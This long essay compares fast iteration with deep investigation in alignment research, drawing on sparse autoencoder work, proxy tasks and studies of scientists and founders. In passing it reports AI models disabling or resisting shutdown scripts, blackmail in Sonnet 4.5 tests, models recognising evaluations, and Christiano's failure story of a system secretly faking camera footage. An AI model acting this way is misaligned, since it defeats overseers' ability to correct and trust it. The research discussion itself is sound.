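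Nanda's team found an equally simple answer when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction. The quick investigation explained Gemini's behaviour but couldn't establish how far the explanation applied to other models.

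### A year of lowering the error

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. Researchers would like to read concepts off these lists, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, giving each concept a direction, meaning its own combination of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites a list x as

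x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m,

where each d is a learned direction, ideally one concept, and each z is the strength of that concept in the text. Most of the z's must be zero. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 directions for a model whose lists hold 2,304 numbers, with about 160 directions active at a time in their main comparison.

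In its standard form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first part is the reconstruction error, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers could therefore compare two autoencoders by asking which had the lower error with the same number of active features.

In April 2024, the Google DeepMind team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team showed that they still worked at scale and found designs with lower error. But it also wanted to know whether they could turn any of a model's internal activity into something people could read. It says it learned little about this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that helped set off the excitement about sparse autoencoders.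 Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be.

### What the proxy tasks showed

The team learned more when it asked what the tool could do. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, disguising some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks. Then they tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text and asked, for example, for it to be repeated in capitals, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting nasty words.

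The team expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, since it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Probes using a single feature did much worse. Those using about twenty did well on familiar prompts but fell behind on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

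The autoencoders were also losing information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt lists instead of the originals, it did only 0.002 worse on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 worse on new kinds, which were the ones the team cared about.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, tested autoencoder probes on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the best of several ordinary methods, then chose again with autoencoder probes among the options to see whether the result improved. With plenty of data, they chose the autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. They had most expected a benefit when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong, but the autoencoders did not help on average in those conditions either.

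Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In an early version of the harmful-intent test, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well, so the comparison somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults with simpler methods. Nanda now thinks sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses but poor for detecting or changing a concept that the researcher has already named.

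### A bad score or too much patience?

A sparse autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error and still give a wrong explanation. Suppose someone walks three kilometres east and then four kilometres north, and the autoencoder receives only the endpoint. It can describe that point as one five-kilometre step to the north-east, a route the person never took. This description reconstructs the endpoint perfectly and uses one direction instead of two, so neither part of the training formula gives the actual route a better score.

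Korznikov and colleagues tested this problem on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, mixing about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in real models, four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the lists. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

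They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

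Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, within the 16 hours Perez allows for a routine experiment. In hindsight, someone could have checked the score overnight before spending a year improving it. The last two rows are closer to practical tasks, and the two versions differ little there too. A proxy task can therefore show that a tool is useful without showing that its features are the ones the model uses.

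A review every two weeks would not have solved the team's problem by itself, because the team could have reported progress at each one as long as new designs kept lowering the error. The team solved the problem by changing its measure of progress, which it could have done while keeping the same long-term question. So I see the episode mainly as evidence against the original measure, and only indirectly as evidence against persistence.

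Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the harmful-intent test measured the right thing either. He expects that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten an ordinary probe. If so, the test had low sensitivity, and failing it is only weak evidence against the tool. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that an ideal autoencoder should win. Nanda replied that he had relied on several failed applications, known flaws in the features, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes. Together these are stronger evidence than one failure, though many of the failed tests may share a fault, because they used the autoencoder to look for a concept that people had chosen in advance. Marks agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should now be much less hopeful.

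### Would Newton have had a theory of change?

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to the reasoning behind the new approach in a comment on the Google DeepMind announcement. He argued that researchers who think about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years tend to steer away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. He thinks open-ended curiosity often drives such discoveries, and that it is nearly impossible to explain in advance how the most important ones will affect the world.

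Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the harmful-intent study, replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from incremental work. He also objected that Ngo wrote as if everyone agreed that partial improvements couldn't do much. Shah thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will work.

In response to Shah's objections, Ngo clarified that he thinks engineering work may reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it can also do harm. He prefers science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a method will work. He considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the field, but fears it could drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

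Newton and Darwin, like Wiles, are examples drawn only from successes. Shah's claim about most progress doesn't settle the matter either, since a few rare discoveries could matter more than all the rest. The better approach depends on how hard alignment is. Shah's advice is sound if many partial improvements would each lower the risk, but it is much less useful if alignment requires a new theory.

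David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, defended curiosity at a workshop the same month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells how Galileo improved the telescope and showed it to the Venetian Senate by pointing it at ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long struggled with whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The story fits a mixed approach quite well, since Galileo had a deep question, an instrument he had improved on a practical task, and a quick way to make observations.

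The team accepts that the objection might be right. Its members want part of the field to do curiosity-driven work, though they disagree about how much. They think most interpretability researchers already favor such work, so one more person would do better to be pragmatic. But they find it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded, which gives a newcomer little basis for deciding what to work on.

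Nanda and his colleagues also describe a success that their own guardrails might have prevented. In a project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring what the "Assistant" character in a language model is, without a clear goal. They found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character, and only then applied it to measurable tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and his colleagues think the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. They attribute the exception to Lindsey's unusually good judgement and his team's early access to new models, both of which most newcomers lack.

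### When the proxy drifts

In 2026, critics raised a different objection, that a proxy task can drift away from its goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. The announcement gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test full of statements like that and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops tracking the goal. The critics consider this good advice but say it doesn't explain how a researcher would notice the drift in time.

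The work on Sonnet 4.5 shows the difficulty. Several adjustments stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring out the blackmail that another adjustment had revealed, so whether it mentioned tests was a poor measure. The researchers also couldn't just choose the adjustment that produced the most bad behaviour, because an adjustment might itself cause bad behaviour. They had to keep investigating what each one did, which is some of the patient work that a proxy task is supposed to make unnecessary.

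A proxy can also go out of date as models change. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is". One commenter expects this to work less well as models become more capable and learn to recognise the trick. The commenter suggests building model organisms that already know about it, so that researchers can test their methods on harder cases now. Those replying under the announcement accept this approach for narrow questions, but doubt that open-ended exploration of an artificial model would reveal much about real ones.

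Other critics worry that proxy tasks may undervalue work that improves understanding without improving a result. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it, yet a proxy task may compare the two only on performance. The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people could predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, then try the change. This answer is reasonable for anyone with a claim to test, but it helps less with deconfusion, where the researcher doesn't yet know what to predict.

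### What full reverse-engineering has produced since

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao agrees that a field needs feedback and says work towards this goal can get it. For example, researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and work up. Unlike reconstruction error, these tests at least measure whether an explanation is right.

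Gao reports progress on them. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. That is over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result fully in a day. But the team does this by training new models designed to be simple, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing ones.

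In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire broke down a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into simpler parts, many of them highly interpretable. It divided up the model's parameters rather than the activations they produce. Its researchers say much work remains before anyone understands how networks use these parts. A model with a trillion parameters is also about 15,000 times larger than the one they studied.

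Gao argues for continuing because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail, especially on future systems unlike today's. One sceptic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that any claim about the model remains uncertain while some hidden part could overturn it. The sceptic also asked how the defenders' work would differ from pragmatic work if they settled for useful but incomplete explanations. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

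In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. He went back to an old image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After making ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to understand. He now thinks people can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and other researchers met it with both praise and scepticism. Understanding individual neurons also doesn't fully explain what a network does with them. But if he is right, sparse autoencoders were an attempt to untangle something that was mostly not tangled, and a team might have had good reason to keep its original question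 and change its tool.

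## What do studies of other researchers and founders show about persisting and switching?

No published study seems to compare fast iteration with deep investigation among alignment researchers. The nearest evidence is about biomedical scientists, company founders, artists and students, and it is indirect because their work gives them different feedback. Grant applicants get scores from a panel and founders can count their sales, but a researcher trying to work out what values are may have neither kind of feedback.

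Two groups of researchers ran experiments. One randomly assigned founders to different kinds of training, and the other gave people creative tasks that lasted minutes. The remaining studies look for patterns in career records, so it's hard to tell from them whether a habit led to success or success made the habit possible. Some of them do include people who failed, whom stories like Wiles's leave out.

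### Long funding and changes of field

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerates early failure and gives its investigators a lot of freedom to experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, reviews its grants on a shorter cycle and is less forgiving when the promised results don't appear. HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists with NIH grants.

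HHMI doesn't pick its investigators at random, so the economists gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time. This helps account for differences that show up in a scientist's record, but a selection committee may also notice things that don't, such as a promising unpublished result. HHMI investigators get freedom and prestige as well as extra time, so it's hard to say how much of their advantage comes from the longer horizon.

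The comparison gives advocates of depth some support. But HHMI protects a scientist while her experiments fail and doesn't require her to stay with one question, so she might drop a project that an NIH grant would have pushed her to finish. A newcomer with a one-year grant has little of this protection, however patient she is.

Switching has drawbacks too. Hill and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. A reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. If so, a scientist's first paper in a new area could do badly and still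 lead to better ones.

People can face this penalty before their careers begin. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), applicants to PhD programmes in a new discipline are at a disadvantage. A reference from someone who publishes in that discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. These are correlations, and people who change discipline may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect these outcomes. Still, anyone coming to alignment from another subject has reason to look for a mentor who already works in the field.

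Changing fields is a much bigger step than dropping a question, though. If Ines stops asking why her model abandons correct answers and starts asking why it flatters people, she keeps her code, her methods and most of what she has read. Turner moved much further, from theorems about power-seeking to experiments on a maze network. The pivot penalty supports Bernstein's warning that alternatives are often worse than they look, but mainly for alternatives far from a researcher's current work.

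### Exploring first, then settling

Perhaps a researcher should do both, in the right order. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied "hot streaks", runs of unusually high-impact work close together in a career. They followed 20,040 scientists, 4,337 film directors and 2,128 artists. For scientists, they measured impact by citations over ten years and sorted papers into topics by their shared references.

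They then scored how varied each scientist's work was in a given period:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_m log p_m) / log n,

where n is the number of papers, m is the number of topics, and each p is the share of papers on one topic. Five papers on five different topics score 1, and five papers on the same topic score 0. Four papers on one topic and one on another score 0.31. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he was working on many different subjects. During the streak he scored 0.25, because he was concentrating on electrospray ionisation, the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

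To see whether Fenn was typical, Liu and colleagues compared real careers with the same careers with the start of the hot streak moved to a random point. In all three professions, work was more varied than expected before a streak and more focused than expected during it. Focus that didn't follow exploration coincided with the start of a streak less often than chance would predict, as did exploration that didn't lead to focus. When scientists explored and then focused, a streak was 19% more likely to begin than at a random point, compared with 21% for artists and 14% for directors.

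These effects are modest. If a streak normally had a 10% chance of beginning at a given moment, the chance would be about 12% when a scientist moved from exploring to focusing. It is also unclear whether the move causes the streak, because a scientist who stumbles on something important will naturally write more papers about it. However, the topic that scientists settled on was less likely to be their most cited or most recent earlier topic, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were simply following up their latest success.

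This pattern is compatible with the pivot penalty, because Hill and colleagues studied how each new piece of work did, while Liu and colleagues studied what came after a varied period. A researcher can learn from a paper with few citations what to work on for the next five years. The PhD study is less encouraging, because it found no advantage in exceptional later work for students who had changed discipline.

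Liu and colleagues could see exploration only when it led to a publication. If Perez tries an idea for a day and drops it, data like these won't include it. Their results are therefore about commitment over several years and can't show whether a newcomer should explore for two weeks or six months before committing.

### The time between failed attempts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, asked what separates people who succeed after repeated failures from those who give up. Their largest science dataset covers 776,721 applications for the NIH's most common research grant, submitted by 139,091 investigators over 30 years. They also studied 58,111 start-ups and 170,350 terrorist attacks, counting an attack as a success if it killed someone. They treated people as having given up if at least five years had passed since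 their last failure.

In all three sets of records, the number of failures in a row before a success was statistically indistinguishable from the number before someone gave up. The number of attempts therefore doesn't seem to explain who eventually succeeded, so advice simply to keep trying is incomplete.

The two groups did differ in timing. Those who later succeeded tended to try again sooner after each failure, while the gaps between the other group's attempts showed no such trend. The difference was visible by the second failure. Given one applicant who eventually got a grant and one who didn't, Yin and colleagues' method would correctly pick the successful one almost 70% of the time, using only the timing of each applicant's first three failures.

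They explain the pattern with a simple model. Each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application, and each part has a quality between 0 and 1. Before trying again, the applicant looks back at her last k attempts and finds the best version of each part. If that version has quality x, she writes a new one with probability

p = (1 − x)^α,

and otherwise reuses the old one. A new version takes time, and its quality is random. With α set to 0.6, as in their simulations, she rewrites a part of quality 0.2 about 87% of the time and a part of quality 0.9 about 25% of the time.

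Whether her applications keep improving depends on how many past attempts she considers, so two applicants with almost the same habits can end up with very different results. If she considers only her last attempt, she will eventually replace a good part with a worse one and lose the good version, so her applications soon stop improving. If she considers the last two, she can go back to the good version, and her applications keep getting better and quicker to write. If she considers three, she improves at the same long-run rate as someone who considers every past attempt.

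This is the closest any of these studies comes to addressing cycle time, but it doesn't clearly favour Perez, because speed in the model is a by-product of keeping what worked. The applicants who stagnate do at least as much work as the others and make more changes, many of them to parts that were already good. A researcher who ran a new experiment every day without using what she had learned from earlier ones would have a short cycle time but could still be stuck, as Steinhardt was for months.

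The records include when people applied but not which parts they reused, so this evidence supports the model only indirectly. An applicant with encouraging reviews might reapply sooner and also be more likely to succeed. But the pattern held when Yin and colleagues left out revised applications. Also, among people with many failures, the two groups' first attempts were about equally good. The evidence that the successful group improved early is weaker for scientists than for the others. A difference as large as the one between the scientists' first and second applications would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The gain is clearer when Yin and colleagues compare first attempts with later ones.

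The study also doesn't show whether an applicant should keep the same research question, because someone could apply five times with five different projects and reuse much of what she learned about writing applications.

### Founders who learned to test their ideas

The best evidence on stopping comes from *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024), which reports four randomised trials with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the founders attended the same number of classes and learned the same business tools, including customer interviews, surveys and experiments. Half also learned to state a theory of why their idea should work, then derive and test predictions from it. The other half used the tools however they liked.

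One founder in London sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers care about solving a problem and don't want technical details, so he predicted that he would sell more by advertising solutions than products. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he still advertised as products.

Interviewers phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. In the table, p is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

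| Trial | Firms | Extra founders who dropped their project | Extra revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 points (p = 0.65) | €10,799 (p = 0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 points (p = 0.04) | €1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 points (p = 0.08) | €3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 points (p = 0.04) | €12,228 (p = 0.16) |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 points (p = 0.001) | €6,999 (p = 0.03) |

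About a third of all the founders dropped their projects, so an extra ten percentage points is a large effect. The trained founders also stopped almost three weeks earlier on average. Although more of them stopped, they earned more as a group, which suggests they weren't abandoning their best ideas.

The revenue result is much less certain than the result on stopping. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned about €1.49 million. That firm alone adds about €3,900 to the average for its half of the sample (roughly 380 firms), which is more than half of the estimated effect. The revenue difference favoured the trained founders in all four trials but was statistically clear in only one.

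The trained founders gave up more readily than the others, but they didn't jump from idea to idea. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change to their business, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reported the first trial, of 116 firms, in 2020. Its results suggested that the training simply led to more changes, but the three later trials didn't confirm this, so the first trial alone was misleading about how founders switch.

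Camuffo and colleagues think the training had two effects. Founders with a theory could rank their ideas in advance and start with better ones. They also became more aware that the theory might be wrong, so they demanded more evidence before committing. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they say future work should test it more directly.

These trials are relevant to stopping rules but didn't quite test one, because nobody told the founders to write down in advance what result would make them quit, as Ines did with her ten percentage points. The founders learned something closer to Nanda's habit of taking a confident prediction and trying to prove it wrong. The trials are good evidence that people can learn this habit in a short course, and that it leads them to drop more projects.

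They are poor evidence about deep investigation because the follow-up was short. A project that would have paid off in its fifth year counts as worthless after 16 months. If the training had led founders to abandon such projects, the training would look like a success in the revenue figures. Benson-Tilsen could accept every number in the table and still think the same habit would lead alignment researchers away from the questions he cares about.

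### Quitting too early and holding on too long

The founders seem to have held on to their ideas too long. *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015) reports what looks like the opposite mistake. In the first of its seven studies, 24 students spent ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. They came up with about 22 ideas each, then predicted how many more they would think of in another ten minutes.

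On average, the students expected to produce about 10 more ideas but produced 15. They were right that they would slow down, but they overestimated how much. The later ideas were also rated slightly more original, averaging 1.88 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.76 for the earlier ones. In another study, Lucas and Nordgren traced the mistake to how difficult creative thinking feels. People take the difficulty as a sign that they are running out of ideas, although it is a normal part of the work. In their last study, this feeling of difficulty made people less willing to pay for a chance to continue, and they earned less as a result.

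A student who keeps listing dishes will almost certainly think of another one, whereas someone can work on a research problem for months and find nothing. Research also takes much longer than the study's task, and nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts over hours, days or weeks (Kellogg Insight, 2016). The study is therefore weak evidence that researchers leave their questions too early, but better evidence that feeling stuck is a poor guide to what another session of work would produce.

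Another difference is that the students had to estimate how many new ideas they would have if they kept working, while the founders had to judge whether one idea they already had was any good. A researcher could easily make both mistakes at once, by giving up too soon on a question while holding on too long to her favourite answer.

One mistake might cause the other. Wentworth's Alice clings to a failing idea because she doubts that she will ever have another. If she is like the students, spending longer on the problem would give her more ideas than she expects.

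## Which kinds of alignment work suit each approach?

We can't tell from studies of scientists and founders how long an alignment researcher should stay with a question, partly because alignment research includes very different kinds of work. A chat with a model takes seconds, while a training run can take weeks. Four conditions account for much of the difference: how much time and other resources a trial takes, how sensitive a quick test is, whether the question is well posed, and how soon the result goes out of date.

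### Four conditions

How long a trial takes mainly affects how much a researcher should think before running it. Suppose that if Ines spends a day planning an experiment, her chance of learning something from it rises from 30% to 45%. If the experiment takes an hour, she shouldn't spend the day planning, because she would learn something every 2.5 working days on average, compared with every 0.4 without planning. If the experiment takes ten days, planning cuts the average wait from 33 days to 24. With these numbers, planning is worthwhile once a trial takes more than two days.

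When a quick test has low sensitivity, a failure is a poor reason to abandon an idea, so the researcher should keep working on it or build a better test. If trials are quick, she can sometimes repeat them. If a behaviour appears in 5% of a model's answers, 59 questions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they take about ten minutes at ten seconds each. Repetition doesn't help if her wording never triggers the behaviour.

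A question is well posed if the researcher can say before the experiment which result would count against her idea. Ines can do this when she asks whether a neutral reply also makes her model change its answer. The question of what values are is not yet well posed in this sense, so someone who cares about it has to keep working on it long enough to find a better version.

Results about particular models can go out of date quickly. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) was already testing their successors. If, for example, each month brings a 10% chance that new models make a finding irrelevant, a finding that takes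 two months has an 81% chance of still mattering when it is ready, and one that takes a year has a 28% chance.

### Behavioural experiments and evaluations

Behavioural experiments usually suit fast iteration on all four counts. In Google DeepMind's quick investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown script, for example, the researchers could test their explanation by changing one instruction, and they knew what result to expect if they were right. With a year's work they might have explained the behaviour more fully, but by then fewer people would have been using that model.

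A behavioural result deserves more time if it keeps appearing in new models. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in models from several developers, so researchers who kept working on it weren't studying a peculiarity of GPT-4o.

Evaluations, the standard tests that developers run on one model after another, also deserve much more of a researcher's time than any one score they produce. A test stays in use after a model and its score are out of date, so any faults in it affect later results too. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, became misleading once the model could recognise them.

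### Model organisms

A model organism takes more work because each attempt requires training a model and then testing it. A bad model can also pass the obvious quick test, as Wang and colleagues' damaged model did.

A researcher can deal with this by training several candidate models quickly, then taking her time to check the one she keeps. She might talk to it about ordinary subjects, test its general abilities, and compare it with a model she trained on harmless data. These checks matter most if she plans to release the model, since its flaws will affect every team that uses it. Skipping a week of checks could lead ten teams to each lose a month testing tools on a damaged model.

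Model organisms go out of date at a moderate rate. One built from last year's model can still show that a tool misses an obvious flaw, but it is less useful for predicting whether the tool will work on a newer model that has learned to recognise the tool.

### Oversight and training methods

Some methods need long training runs no matter how efficient the researcher is. A strict limit of one day per experiment would have ruled out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its outputs.

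Quick tests often fail to detect that such a method works, partly because a small model may be unable to benefit from a method that would help a large one. But a successful method can outlast the model it was developed on. Developers kept using human feedback for one chat model after another, so the early months of work remained useful.

This kind of work therefore suits long commitment and careful planning, with substitutes that need less compute, such as best-of-N sampling, tried before the full run. Even a successful run leaves open whether an oversight method will work on AI systems whose work people can't judge unaided, because researchers mostly have to test these methods on systems whose work people can still judge.

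### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers often have trials that are quick to run but not very sensitive, such as the sixteen probes that failed to detect the board state inside Othello-GPT. The question was well posed, since the model predicted legal moves and must have had some way of doing so. Nanda could therefore keep working on it and still answer each small question within minutes.

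How long a result stays current depends on the model it describes. Othello-GPT will never change, so Nanda's explanation of it can't go out of date, but the explanation is useful only to the extent that larger models store facts in similar ways. A finding about how a commercial model recognises tests may help its developer straight away and be obsolete by the next release.

Interpretability questions aren't always well posed, as the year spent improving sparse autoencoders showed. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks are one remedy, because they require researchers to say what success would let them do.

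### Theory in short cycles

Theoretical work can suit fast iteration as well as deep investigation. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He worries most about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects an algorithm if it is too costly to compete with less safe ones.

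Christiano wants an algorithm that would work whatever researchers later discover about neural networks. This is a much higher standard than working in practice, but each trial takes less work because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it would really behave. He can also consider very simple or extreme cases, because a good algorithm should handle those too.

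Christiano starts with a system that learns from human feedback. It predicts what its cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses plans that lead to highly rated ones. In his failure story, the system comes to understand the world better than the people rating it, and finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and feeds them pleasant fake footage, which people rate higher than any real future. Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen, but it contradicted nothing he knew about the world, so he looked for a better algorithm.

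One possible improvement is to give people AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Iterated amplification, a method Christiano spent years developing, takes a similar approach. But the system may model things its cameras don't show, such as what code is running on a computer. It learned to do this through a long training process that nobody can divide into small pieces for the assistants, so they may be unable to tell anyone that the plan is bad.

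Imitative generalization, another of Christiano's candidates, is meant to solve this problem by searching for a description of the world that people can understand and use to make the same predictions. His first story of how it could fail was wrong because it required the AI to simulate the world atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He then replaced the atoms with a simpler description that people would still find alien, and the problem came back.

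None of this required a training run, but Christiano kept working on the larger question for years. He remembers discussing a difficulty with iterated amplification at a workshop around 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes, and in 2021 he was looking for ways around its main remaining limitation.

Rohin Shah asked Christiano in a comment how he decides that a failure story is good enough for him to return to looking for an algorithm. Christiano replied that his bar is low because he treats a story as plausible until something proves otherwise. He therefore drops algorithms readily but keeps working on the same question. If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the failures into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a kind of success.

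Benson-Tilsen recommends inventing proposals and breaking them, an exercise he calls Builder/Breaker, which works in a similar way. A beginner might break five proposals, do something else, come up with one or two more, and break those along with some from the literature. Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to do this up to ten times as often as they otherwise would, so someone who would have examined one proposal a month might examine two or three a week. He also suggests asking afterwards how they could have reached the same thought faster.

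Passing one of these trials is weak evidence that a proposal is safe, because someone who can't think of a failure may just lack imagination. At best, Christiano expects to have convincing arguments, not a proof, that the algorithm is safe, and some years of trying and failing to find a plausible way for it to go wrong.

The test can also be too strict, because a method that fails in the worst case may work well on the models people actually build. Christiano's story rules out human feedback as a complete solution, yet developers have found it very useful. He wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time, because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights would come and that only empirical work would matter.

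Another objection is that his stories involve neural networks doing unrealistically simple things, such as simulating physics. Christiano answers that a method that fails on simple reasoning probably won't work on complicated reasoning either. He admits that "plausible story" is a vague standard, but points out that early cryptographers also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually turned them into exact definitions. So researchers can begin building and breaking proposals before they have fully defined their question, and doing so may make the question clearer.

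The table gives rough judgements for typical projects of each kind.

| Kind of work | Cost of a trial | Sensitivity of a quick test | Well posed? | How long results last | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural experiments | Seconds to hours | High with enough samples | Usually | Months | Short cycles, early exit |
| Model organisms | Hours to days | Fair, but bad models can pass | Usually | A year or so | Quick building, slow checking |
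| Oversight and training methods | Days to months | Often low | Partly | Years | Careful planning, long commitment |
| Interpretability | Seconds to hours | Often low | Sometimes | Varies | Short cycles, long commitment |
| Theory | Hours to weeks | Uncertain | Rarely at first | Years, if the assumptions hold | Short cycles, long commitment |

### When AI agents make trials cheap

AI agents are changing how much human work a trial takes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may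 have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' abilities may not have improved by that much.

The success rate also depends on the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. An agent can do much of the watching during a three-week training run, but the run still takes three weeks. Agents can therefore speed up behavioural experiments more easily than trials of a new training method.

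Agents are also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. A newcomer with a small grant can't afford that.

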